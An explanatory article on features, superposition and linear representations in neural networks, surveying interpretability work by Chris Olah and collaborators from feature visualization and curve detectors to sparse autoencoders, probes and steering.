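# Features and Superposition in Neural Networks: The Work of Chris Olah and Collaborators

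## Neurons, activations and the search for units of meaning

Features and superposition are two ideas in the study of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognition. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in Korean. Superposition is a way of storing more features than the network has dimensions. Chris Olah, who has worked at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, developed both ideas with a changing group of colleagues from 2017 on. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a network does from the numbers inside it.

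Those numbers are easy to obtain. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a 2023 summary for general readers, points out that researchers can record every neuron of an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Neuroscientists can't do this with a living brain. But no programmer wrote the rules that the numbers encode, so nobody has a list of what the numbers mean.

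### What a neuron computes

A neuron in such a network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In the earlier networks discussed here that function is usually ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

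a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on those inputs. When the activation is well above zero, researchers say the neuron fires.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which measure how strongly wheels, windows and fur show up in a photograph. Its weights are 0.8, 0.5 and −1.0, and its bias is −0.2. A photograph of a car might give inputs of 2, 1 and 0. The total is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.9, and ReLU leaves it at 1.9. A dog sitting at a window might give 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 0 + 0.5 − 2.0 − 0.2 = −1.7, which ReLU turns into 0. So the neuron fires for the car but not for the dog. An input excites the neuron if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative.

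This example is unrealistic in that its inputs came with labels. In a real network, only the first inputs, such as the brightness of pixels, have a known meaning. Units deeper in the network are identified only by their position, such as "layer mixed4a, unit 11", which doesn't tell us what they represent.

Without the cut at zero, there would be no point in having many layers, because any stack of weighted sums collapses into a single weighted sum. Doubling a number and then tripling it, for example, is the same as multiplying it by six. The nonlinear function prevents this collapse and lets later neurons respond to conditions that no single weighted sum could pick out.

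A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, and the next layer takes their activations as its inputs. The activations of a layer, written as a list, form a vector. Three neurons with activations 1.9, 0 and 0.4 give the vector (1.9, 0, 0.4), which is also a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. In the same way, a layer of 512 neurons gives a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

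Training sets the weights and biases. Engineers start with random values, run examples through the network and measure how wrong its outputs are with a formula called the loss. They then use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss slightly, and repeat the procedure an enormous number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ for every input. Most of the arguments in this field depend on the relation between the two. The weights are what the network has learned, but they act on activations, so understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations at both its ends represent.

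### Two kinds of network

Much of the early evidence comes from a single image classifier, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which Google researchers built in 2014. It takes a photograph and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same weights at every position in the picture. A neuron that detects curves therefore has a grid of activations, one for each patch of the image, and Olah's group generally counts the grid as one neuron. By that count, according to Distill, the online journal that published the early work, the network has around 10,000 unique neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

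Researchers had a rough idea of what they would find there. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article with the same title, describes InceptionV1 as building textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns. But by the time the group began to publish its detailed study of the network in 2020, a body of sceptical work had suggested that such networks rely mostly on texture, or that neurons with an apparent meaning were misleading.

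The other kind of network is the transformer, the design behind current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that most later interpretability work has kept. The model first turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, an old name for a plain network of neurons). A final step turns the vector into predictions.

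The residual stream is a running vector at each position in the text that passes through every layer. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP layers work on each position separately, and they contain the neurons. The residual stream has no neurons because no nonlinear function acts on its entries one at a time.

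A neuron in an MLP layer affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the activation is 2 and the fixed vector begins (0.1, −0.3, …), the neuron adds (0.2, −0.6, …). If the activation is 4, it adds twice as much in the same direction.

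The stream has little room for all these additions. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues consider the midpoint of a 50-layer model. Each half of the model contains 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the first half can pass information to the second only through the stream.

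Recent language models use a slightly different kind of neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study a model whose neurons multiply the output of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, by a second weighted sum. These neurons can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and both need explaining, whereas a ReLU neuron's activations are never negative.

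### Reading a network like a program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering, which means working out how software operates from its compiled version alone. A network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, so a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Reading a network like a program would likewise require identifying its variables.

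A neural network has too many possible states for anyone to catalogue what it does in each one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a layer of 512 neurons. Even if each neuron is treated as simply on or off, a layer of that size has 2⁵¹² possible states, or about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But if the layer divides into parts that a person can understand one at a time, it needs only one description per part. Writing thousands of these descriptions would take a long time, but it would be possible.

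Olah came to think that considering only realistic inputs doesn't help enough, though he was once quite invested in the idea. Those inputs are the only ones a network has to deal with, and they are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. But almost any object can enter a photograph from any side, and each possibility is another way for realistic pictures to vary. Other methods look only at how the network behaves around one particular input. They can be informative about that input, but they don't answer the general question.

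The comparison with software assumes that a network has something like variables to recover. A compiled program has them because a programmer wrote it that way, but a network is produced by training, which rewards a low loss whether or not the network's internals divide neatly into parts. Olah's argument establishes what an interpreter would need, not that networks provide it, and he accordingly assumes "for a moment" that independent features exist.

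The neuron is the natural first candidate for the unit of meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks behave like this, but many don't, and the paper reports that such neurons are rare in language models.

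Neuroscientists had long faced much the same choice. The brain could give each concept its own cell, or it could represent a concept as a pattern over many cells, none of which means much alone. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) explains the difference with coloured shapes, using examples that go back to a 1989 paper by Thorpe. With one cell for each combination, sixteen coloured shapes need sixteen cells. With patterns, they need only four, because four cells that can each be on or off have sixteen possible states. But one cell per combination lets a later neuron use a weighted sum to pick out any selection, such as black circles and white triangles but not white circles or black triangles. It also lets the cells represent two objects at the same time. With the four-cell code, a weighted sum can't pick out most such selections, and two patterns laid on top of each other may look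 like a third. Thorpe also described codes in between, including one with a cell for each colour and a cell for each shape, so that a red circle turns on two cells. The ideal classifier in *Toy Models* resembles this last code, because each neuron has a single meaning and a picture is represented as a combination of those meanings.

### The people and the papers

Olah's group began by studying individual neurons and moved away from them in steps. In November 2017, while Olah was at Google, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described a method for finding out what a neuron responds to. The method starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the chosen neuron's activation. Many of the resulting pictures were recognisable, and they showed, for example, that one neuron responded to balls of various kinds. Another neuron responded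 to the faces of two types of animal and also to the bodies of cars. From cases like that, *Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". Olah and his colleagues wrote that they had almost no clue how to choose meaningful combinations of neurons, or whether any combinations were especially meaningful. In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a free software library that let other people make the same kind of pictures.

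By 2020 Olah had moved to OpenAI, where he and five colleagues, again including Ludwig Schubert, wrote *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020). The essay proposed studying individual neurons, and even individual weights, in detail, spending thousands of hours on them if necessary. It made three claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. *Zoom In* called these claims deliberately speculative and compared them with three claims about living cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. It also introduced two terms that are central to much of the later argument, "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several unrelated things and "superposition" for the suspected cause.

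The next papers came from Anthropic and dealt with transformers. The first, the *Mathematical Framework* of December 2021, left out the MLP layers, partly because the group had had much less success understanding them. *Toy Models of Superposition* returned to the unsolved problem in September 2022, using very small networks and artificial data so that the researchers knew the features in advance and could see how a network stored them. Nelson Elhage led it with collaborators at Anthropic and Harvard, including Tristan Hume, Catherine Olsson and Martin Wattenberg, and Olah was the last author. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues turned to a real but tiny language model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations of the model's 512 neurons in terms of a much larger set of learned directions, up to 131,072 in the largest run. They proposed these directions,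 instead of neurons, as the units of meaning. Shan Carter, who had co-written *Zoom In*, also worked on the paper.

In an essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding how neural networks work internally. Amodei is not a neutral judge, as he more or less acknowledges there, and he co-authored the 2021 and 2022 papers. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the question of how to interpret this whole line of work by arguing that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its best-known examples.

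## What counts as a feature

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes three claims, about features, circuits and universality, and presents them both as statements of fact and as advice on how to study networks. The first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of a network and that each one corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron. Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even networks trained for different tasks.

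The group's research could have continued without universality, but hardly any of it would remain without features. If universality were false, they wrote, circuits research would have to focus on a few important models, much as anatomists might focus on a few species if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. Features are more basic because circuits consist of them by definition. Superposition has no meaning unless there are features to count, and sparse autoencoders would have nothing to find. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the interest in superposition that followed the 2022 toy models prompted the work on these autoencoders.

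### Making a picture that excites a neuron

Much of the evidence for features in image networks starts from feature visualization, which turns random noise into a picture that excites a chosen neuron. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and researchers adjust the pixels instead, changing them all a little at each step:

x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values and a(x) is the neuron's activation on that image. The gradient, ∇ₓa(x), lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel value rises, and η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Each picture in the 2017 Google Research article took 2,560 steps of a more elaborate version of this rule.

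Without constraints, the rule produces an image full of noise and fine patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularisation, to keep the image readable. They can blur the image slightly at each step, although this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale it at random before each step, so that only patterns the neuron still responds to after small movements build up. Or they can train a separate model of natural images and keep the image close to what that model has learned. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the separate model.

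Feature visualization is useful mainly because it separates what makes a neuron activate from what merely appears alongside it. A photograph that excites a neuron contains many objects and textures, any of which might be responsible. A feature visualization starts as noise, and apart from the effects of the constraints, whatever replaces the noise is there because it raised the neuron's activation.

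A single picture can still mislead. For one neuron in the Google Research article, the basic method produced a picture of eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then added a diversity term, which rewards a batch of pictures for differing from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had a texture like fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to fur, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

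Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what excites a neuron in InceptionV1. Participants saw pictures that excite a neuron and chose which of two new photographs would excite it too. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The synthetic pictures therefore help, but less than photographs found by a simple search through the dataset. The test was fairly easy, since the two photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range.

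Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They took the output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for one category, and compared how the network processes the visualization of a category with how it processes photographs of that category. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the network's processing of a cat visualization was about as unlike its processing of cat photographs as its processing of aeroplane or pizza photographs was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualization and the photographs therefore activate the same output unit largely through different paths in the network.

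Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what feature visualization can guarantee. Knowing which images excite a neuron most and least, and how strongly, isn't enough to tell whether a new photograph will produce a high or a low activation. For almost any neuron, there could be another with the same two extremes that behaves quite differently in between. The proof leaves open whether typical neurons are that erratic. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading. They recommend using feature visualization to come up with explanations, and other methods to confirm them.

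### Do curve detectors detect curves?

Olah's group had already used other methods alongside the pictures, most thoroughly on the curve detectors of InceptionV1. These are ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most to a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) presents them as a test case for sceptics. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or cars. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw artificially. The work took months, although the group had expected it to take a week.

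Saying that a neuron detects curves could mean that curves themselves make it fire, rather than something that tends to come with them. It could also mean that the neuron fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures, or that it fires only for curves. The group wanted to establish all three, and also that the ten neurons together respond to curves in every orientation.

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. This is evidence that the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that often appears with them. For example, many of the photographs that most excite the neuron 3b:379 show clocks, but its visualizations show curves. The consistent results also make it unlikely that a different stimulus excites the neurons just as strongly. But a neuron could still respond more weakly to something else, which these visualizations wouldn't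 reveal because they show only what excites it most.

To check the rest of the range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly 3b:379 had responded. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. But it fires in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations are weak. To judge how much the weak ones matter, the group calculated each activation level's contribution to the neuron's average output by multiplying the level by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases contributes as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output.

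The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. The group attributed it to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and found faint curves hard to judge. The group worked out which neurons in the previous layer had made 3b:379 fire on each image, and made a picture from the result. In these pictures, many of the supposedly unrelated images appeared to contain subtle curves. But this check isn't fully independent, because the pictures are made using the same weights whose function is in question.

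Drawings gave the group more control by showing a curve on a plain background, without an object such as a clock or a wheel. Some drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average in the dataset. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. The group also drew angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would excite the neurons. Angles excited them to some extent, but the response grew as the corner became rounder. However, the detectors are fragile, since tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation dramatically.

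Next, the group took photographs that excite one of the neurons and rotated them. As the first neuron stopped firing, the one for the next orientation started. There would be no reason for this pattern if the ten neurons were responding to ten different things that happened to involve curves.

All of these tests look only at a neuron's input and output. The weights provide a different kind of evidence. A curve detector in mixed3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each pair of neurons. Where the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve are in the right places. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, though they didn't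 understand the role of many small weights. In the next layer, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which makes it unlikely that the network uses the detectors mainly for something unrelated to curves.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how curve detection works. The artificial neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. If the account had missed an essential step, the responses probably wouldn't have matched. But the comparison used only drawn curves, so it couldn't show whether the neurons also respond to other things.

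These results make a strong case that the neurons detect curves. Only one of them relies directly on visualizing the neuron, so the objections of Geirhos and colleagues don't affect most of the evidence. As Olah and colleagues acknowledged, the results don't rule out a rare or weak secondary response. They also don't establish how common such neurons are. The group's belief that the typical neuron (or, failing that, some other direction) is understandable rested on thousands of hours of looking at neurons, but only a few families were studied nearly this thoroughly.

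### Less obvious features, and other networks

People would expect to find curves, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of features that the researchers hadn't expected, which suggests that they could recognise more than what they already had in mind. Fifteen neurons in the layer before mixed3b fire when fine detail lies on one side and a smooth area on the other, as when a hummingbird's feathers stand out against a blurred background. They also fire where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so they don't respond only to the edges of objects. The weights show that each neuron combines the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse, in a different spatial arrangement. Later neurons use the output of these detectors, along with other signals, to detect where an object ends.

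A more complicated example is a set of neurons for dogs' heads. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored pathway for heads that face right, and the two inhibit each other. Both pathways then excite later neurons, which respond to a head facing either way. A simpler mechanism would respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate one.

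The evidence for universality was weaker, and the group called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but neurons that detect different features can also be correlated, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be. Later work on high-low frequency detectors gave somewhat stronger evidence. It found families of them in four networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the networks whose weights the group examined, the detectors again had a fine-pattern and a coarse-pattern component.

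*Zoom In* also proposed a more demanding test. Finding a feature in artificial networks and then discovering it in animals would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something close, reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded neurons in mice, trained an artificial network to predict the responses, and used it to generate varied images that should all excite the same neuron, much like feature visualization with a diversity term. The neurons responded strongly when the mice were shown these images. For many neurons, one part of the visual field had to contain a certain fine texture, in any position, while the other part had to contain a fixed and generally coarser pattern.

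Ding and colleagues consider this a close parallel to the detectors in artificial networks, although the artificial detectors don't seem to need a fixed pattern on the smooth side. The parallel comes from an early stage of vision, where universality was already most plausible, and it provides little evidence about whether two language models share their more abstract features.

### Three attempts at a definition

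So far, "feature" has meant roughly "the sort of thing that a curve detector detects". *Curve Detectors* contains an example of why it is hard to be more exact. One neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, appears to respond to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Whether an observer counts one feature or several therefore depends on whether they have the idea of a tilted circle.

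The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as any function of the input that gives a single number, and a meaningful feature as one that responds to a property people can put into words. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and weren't fully satisfied with any of them.

The broadest definition is that a feature is any function of the input. This includes curves, but it also includes arbitrary mixtures. Let c be the amount of cat in a picture and k the amount of car. The sum s = c + k and the difference d = c − k are also functions of the input, and they contain the same information as c and k, since c = (s + d)/2 and k = (s − d)/2. Cat and car seem to be real features, and the sum and the difference seem to be mixtures of them, but under this definition all four count equally as features. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would have one feature,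 "cat plus car", and no neuron could mix features. Every network would also represent infinitely many features, so it would be trivially true that a network has more features than dimensions.

Another option is to count only properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had yet recognised, the structure would matter to its predictions but wouldn't count as a feature. High-low frequency detectors raise a milder version of this problem. The property they detect would have become a feature when researchers identified it, even though the network hadn't changed.

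Human understanding is also an unreliable test. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that people can find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which the apparent meaning of a direction changed dramatically depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The definition also doesn't clearly exclude mixtures, since anyone can understand "a cat or a car". The dog-head neurons respond to either of two things as well, a head facing left or a head facing right, and this counts as one feature because people judge the two cases to be related.

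For their own paper, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition that does not depend on human judgment. A feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Curves qualify because curve detectors keep appearing in capable image networks. AlphaFold's unknown structure would qualify if larger versions of the system reliably had a neuron for it, whether or not any chemist understood it. "Cat plus car" would presumably not qualify, because a network with enough neurons would represent cats and cars with separate ones.

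Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition is slightly circular. To check that a neuron in the larger network represents only one property, a researcher already has to know what counts as one property. The definition also assumes part of what the group wanted to discover, because if features are by definition what large networks reliably form, finding the same features in many large networks is no surprise. For properties that so far appear only in mixed neurons, the group could only hope that a larger network would separate them, which is close to assuming that lack of space causes the mixing.

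It is also unclear how large the network must be. Language models are generally much bigger than InceptionV1, yet Elhage and colleagues reported that neurons with a single clear meaning were rarer in them. This is compatible with the definition, because language may involve far more features than photographs do. But if a failure to find separate neurons can always mean that the network was too small, it is hard to say what result would count against the definition. Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to settle on a definition too early, and they avoided the problem in their own experiments by using artificial data.

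### What remains unsettled

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues list the nature of features among the most significant open questions in the field, and say that nobody has a satisfying formal definition. This criticism comes partly from insiders, since several Anthropic researchers contributed to the review, as did Martin Wattenberg, who worked on "Toy Models of Superposition". The review notes that people use "feature" for several different ideas, and that many therefore prefer to call the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns "latents". Calling them features makes it easy to assume that the original network represents whatever the autoencoder produces.

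Olah and his collaborators think the lack of a foundation for the concept of a feature also leaves it unclear what superposition is. It may be a true account of how networks store information, or only a useful way of describing them, in which case another way of dividing up a network might work better. They don't think research has to wait for an answer, because even a confused concept can be useful in practice.

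*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because the methods for extracting features can find interpretable ones even where there is no superposition. So finding many interpretable features doesn't prove that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Proving that would require a way to count features that doesn't depend on the extraction method, and researchers haven't agreed on one for real networks.

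## Features as directions

Although Olah and his colleagues never settled on a definition of a feature, they made a definite claim about the form that features take inside a network. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations, that the feature's strength is the length along this direction, and that features present at the same time add up. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues put this as a formula:

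h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, W₁ is the direction of the first feature, and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present.

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions. The feature "this text is in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and "this text is about cooking" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length 1. A French recipe in which the features have strengths 3 and 1 gives

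h = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8)

Neither entry of the vector (2.6, 1.8) represents a feature by itself. We can recover a feature's value by taking the dot product of the vector and the feature's direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3 for French and 2.6 × 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.6 = 1 for cooking. These values are exact because the two directions are perpendicular. If they weren't, each result would include some of the other feature.

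A neuron also computes a dot product before it applies its nonlinear function. For a neuron in the next layer with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, that dot product would be the strength of the French feature.

The word "linear" describes only how features combine into activations. Recognising French may still take many nonlinear steps. The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features. Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, treats linearity and interpretability as separate assumptions, since a network could have a direction for a property that nobody understands.

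### When the axes mean something

The formula allows a feature to lie along any direction, so it doesn't explain why some features, such as the curves in InceptionV1, line up with single neurons. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues first ask whether the architecture treats the axes differently from other directions. If it does, the space has a privileged basis.

ReLU does treat the axes differently from other directions, because it acts on each number separately. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

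This favors features that line up with neurons. The cut at zero can remove weak signs of a feature without affecting anything else if that feature has its own neuron. When two features are spread over the same two neurons, the cut acts on mixtures of them, so the strength of one can determine whether the other gets through. A privileged basis therefore makes alignment more likely, though other pressures can outweigh this advantage.

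The residual stream has no such step. Each layer reads from it and writes to it with weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in the *Mathematical Framework* that an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every layer's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In the example above, a rotation could move the French direction to (1, 0), and a neuron with weights of 1 and 0 would then get the same total as before. There is therefore little point in interpreting any single number in the stream on its own.

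Trained models don't quite fit this theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these dimensions sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, a strong feature would spread thinly over all the dimensions. The researchers also trained versions of the model that applied a fixed random rotation whenever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These versions showed no sign of special dimensions but performed just as well, so the model didn't need such dimensions.

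They suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each weight. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same small model once with Adam and once with ordinary gradient descent. The extreme dimensions appeared only with Adam. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a similar effect in a matrix-fitting problem, where rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change gradient descent's. The theory is therefore right about the architecture but doesn't account for the training algorithm.

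### Why a network would use directions

Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural way for a network to represent features, because most of its arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A neuron fires more strongly the better the input matches its weights, so a feature's strength is naturally represented as length along a direction. The next layer can then read that feature in one step, whereas decoding a more complicated representation might take several layers. Directions may also help a network generalise. If French text always adds the same vector to the activations, a neuron that has learned to respond to French in recipes will also respond to it in contracts.

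These arguments show that directions would be efficient, but not that training produces them. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified mathematical model of language, learning to predict the next token leads to linear representations of the underlying concepts, whatever the network's architecture.

However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this proof covers only the last layer, just before the model turns its vector into predictions. Experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

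### From word vectors to steering

The best-known evidence that features are directions came in 2013, before transformers, when Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting the vectors a network had learned for words could complete analogies. For example, king − man + woman comes out close to queen. We would expect this if gender were a direction, because the step from man to woman would then be the same as the step from king to queen. But the arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, a popular set of word vectors called GloVe got 75% of such analogies right on one test and less than 30% on a larger one.

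Later researchers looked for directions inside networks with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, fitted to predict some property. Nanda and colleagues used them to test whether a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time. The network represented the board with directions, and the first probes' low accuracy, which had seemed to suggest a nonlinear representation, came from choosing the wrong features. This removed an apparent counterexample to the hypothesis, but it also shows how easily a defender could blame any failure on the choice of features.

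Probes have found directions for many other properties. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes directions for dates, the locations of places and whether a statement is true. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by changing the activations along it. This is called steering when the aim is to push the model towards some behaviour. When Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusing requests by subtracting one average activation vector from another. Adding this vector to the activations influenced refusals, as did removing its direction from them. Such results are stronger evidence than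 probes provide, because they show that a direction affects what the model does.

Probes and steering don't test quite the same claim, though. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress that a direction for reading a feature is a different mathematical object from a direction for adding it. Suppose that feature A adds multiples of (1, 0) to the activations and feature B adds multiples of (0.6, 0.8). The weights that read A without picking up B are (1, −0.75), because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Adding (1, −0.75) to the activations would strengthen A but also weaken B. A direction that works well as a probe may therefore be the wrong one for steering.

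Some of what language models learn doesn't seem to be linear. Lee and colleagues describe research in which a linear formula could turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital. No such formula worked for companies and their chief executives, although the model had learned both relations well. Linear relations tended to appear when the two names often occurred together in the training data.

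Smith distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The evidence clearly supports the weak hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. They propose that researchers make the claim about one named feature at a time, in a particular model, layer and dataset, and state whether they mean that the feature can be read out or that the model uses it.

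### Circles and curves

The days of the week are a clear counterexample to the strong version. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, an ideal version of the circle puts day d at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

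With the days of the week arranged in a circle, Sunday is next to Monday, whereas on a line they would be at opposite ends. Moving two days ahead means turning by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day.

A circle needs two dimensions, but so does any pair of ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore asked whether the circle could be split into simpler parts. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as they suggest latitude and longitude do, or into parts that never occur together, like different breeds of dog. The circle doesn't split neatly in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and representing most days of the week requires both.

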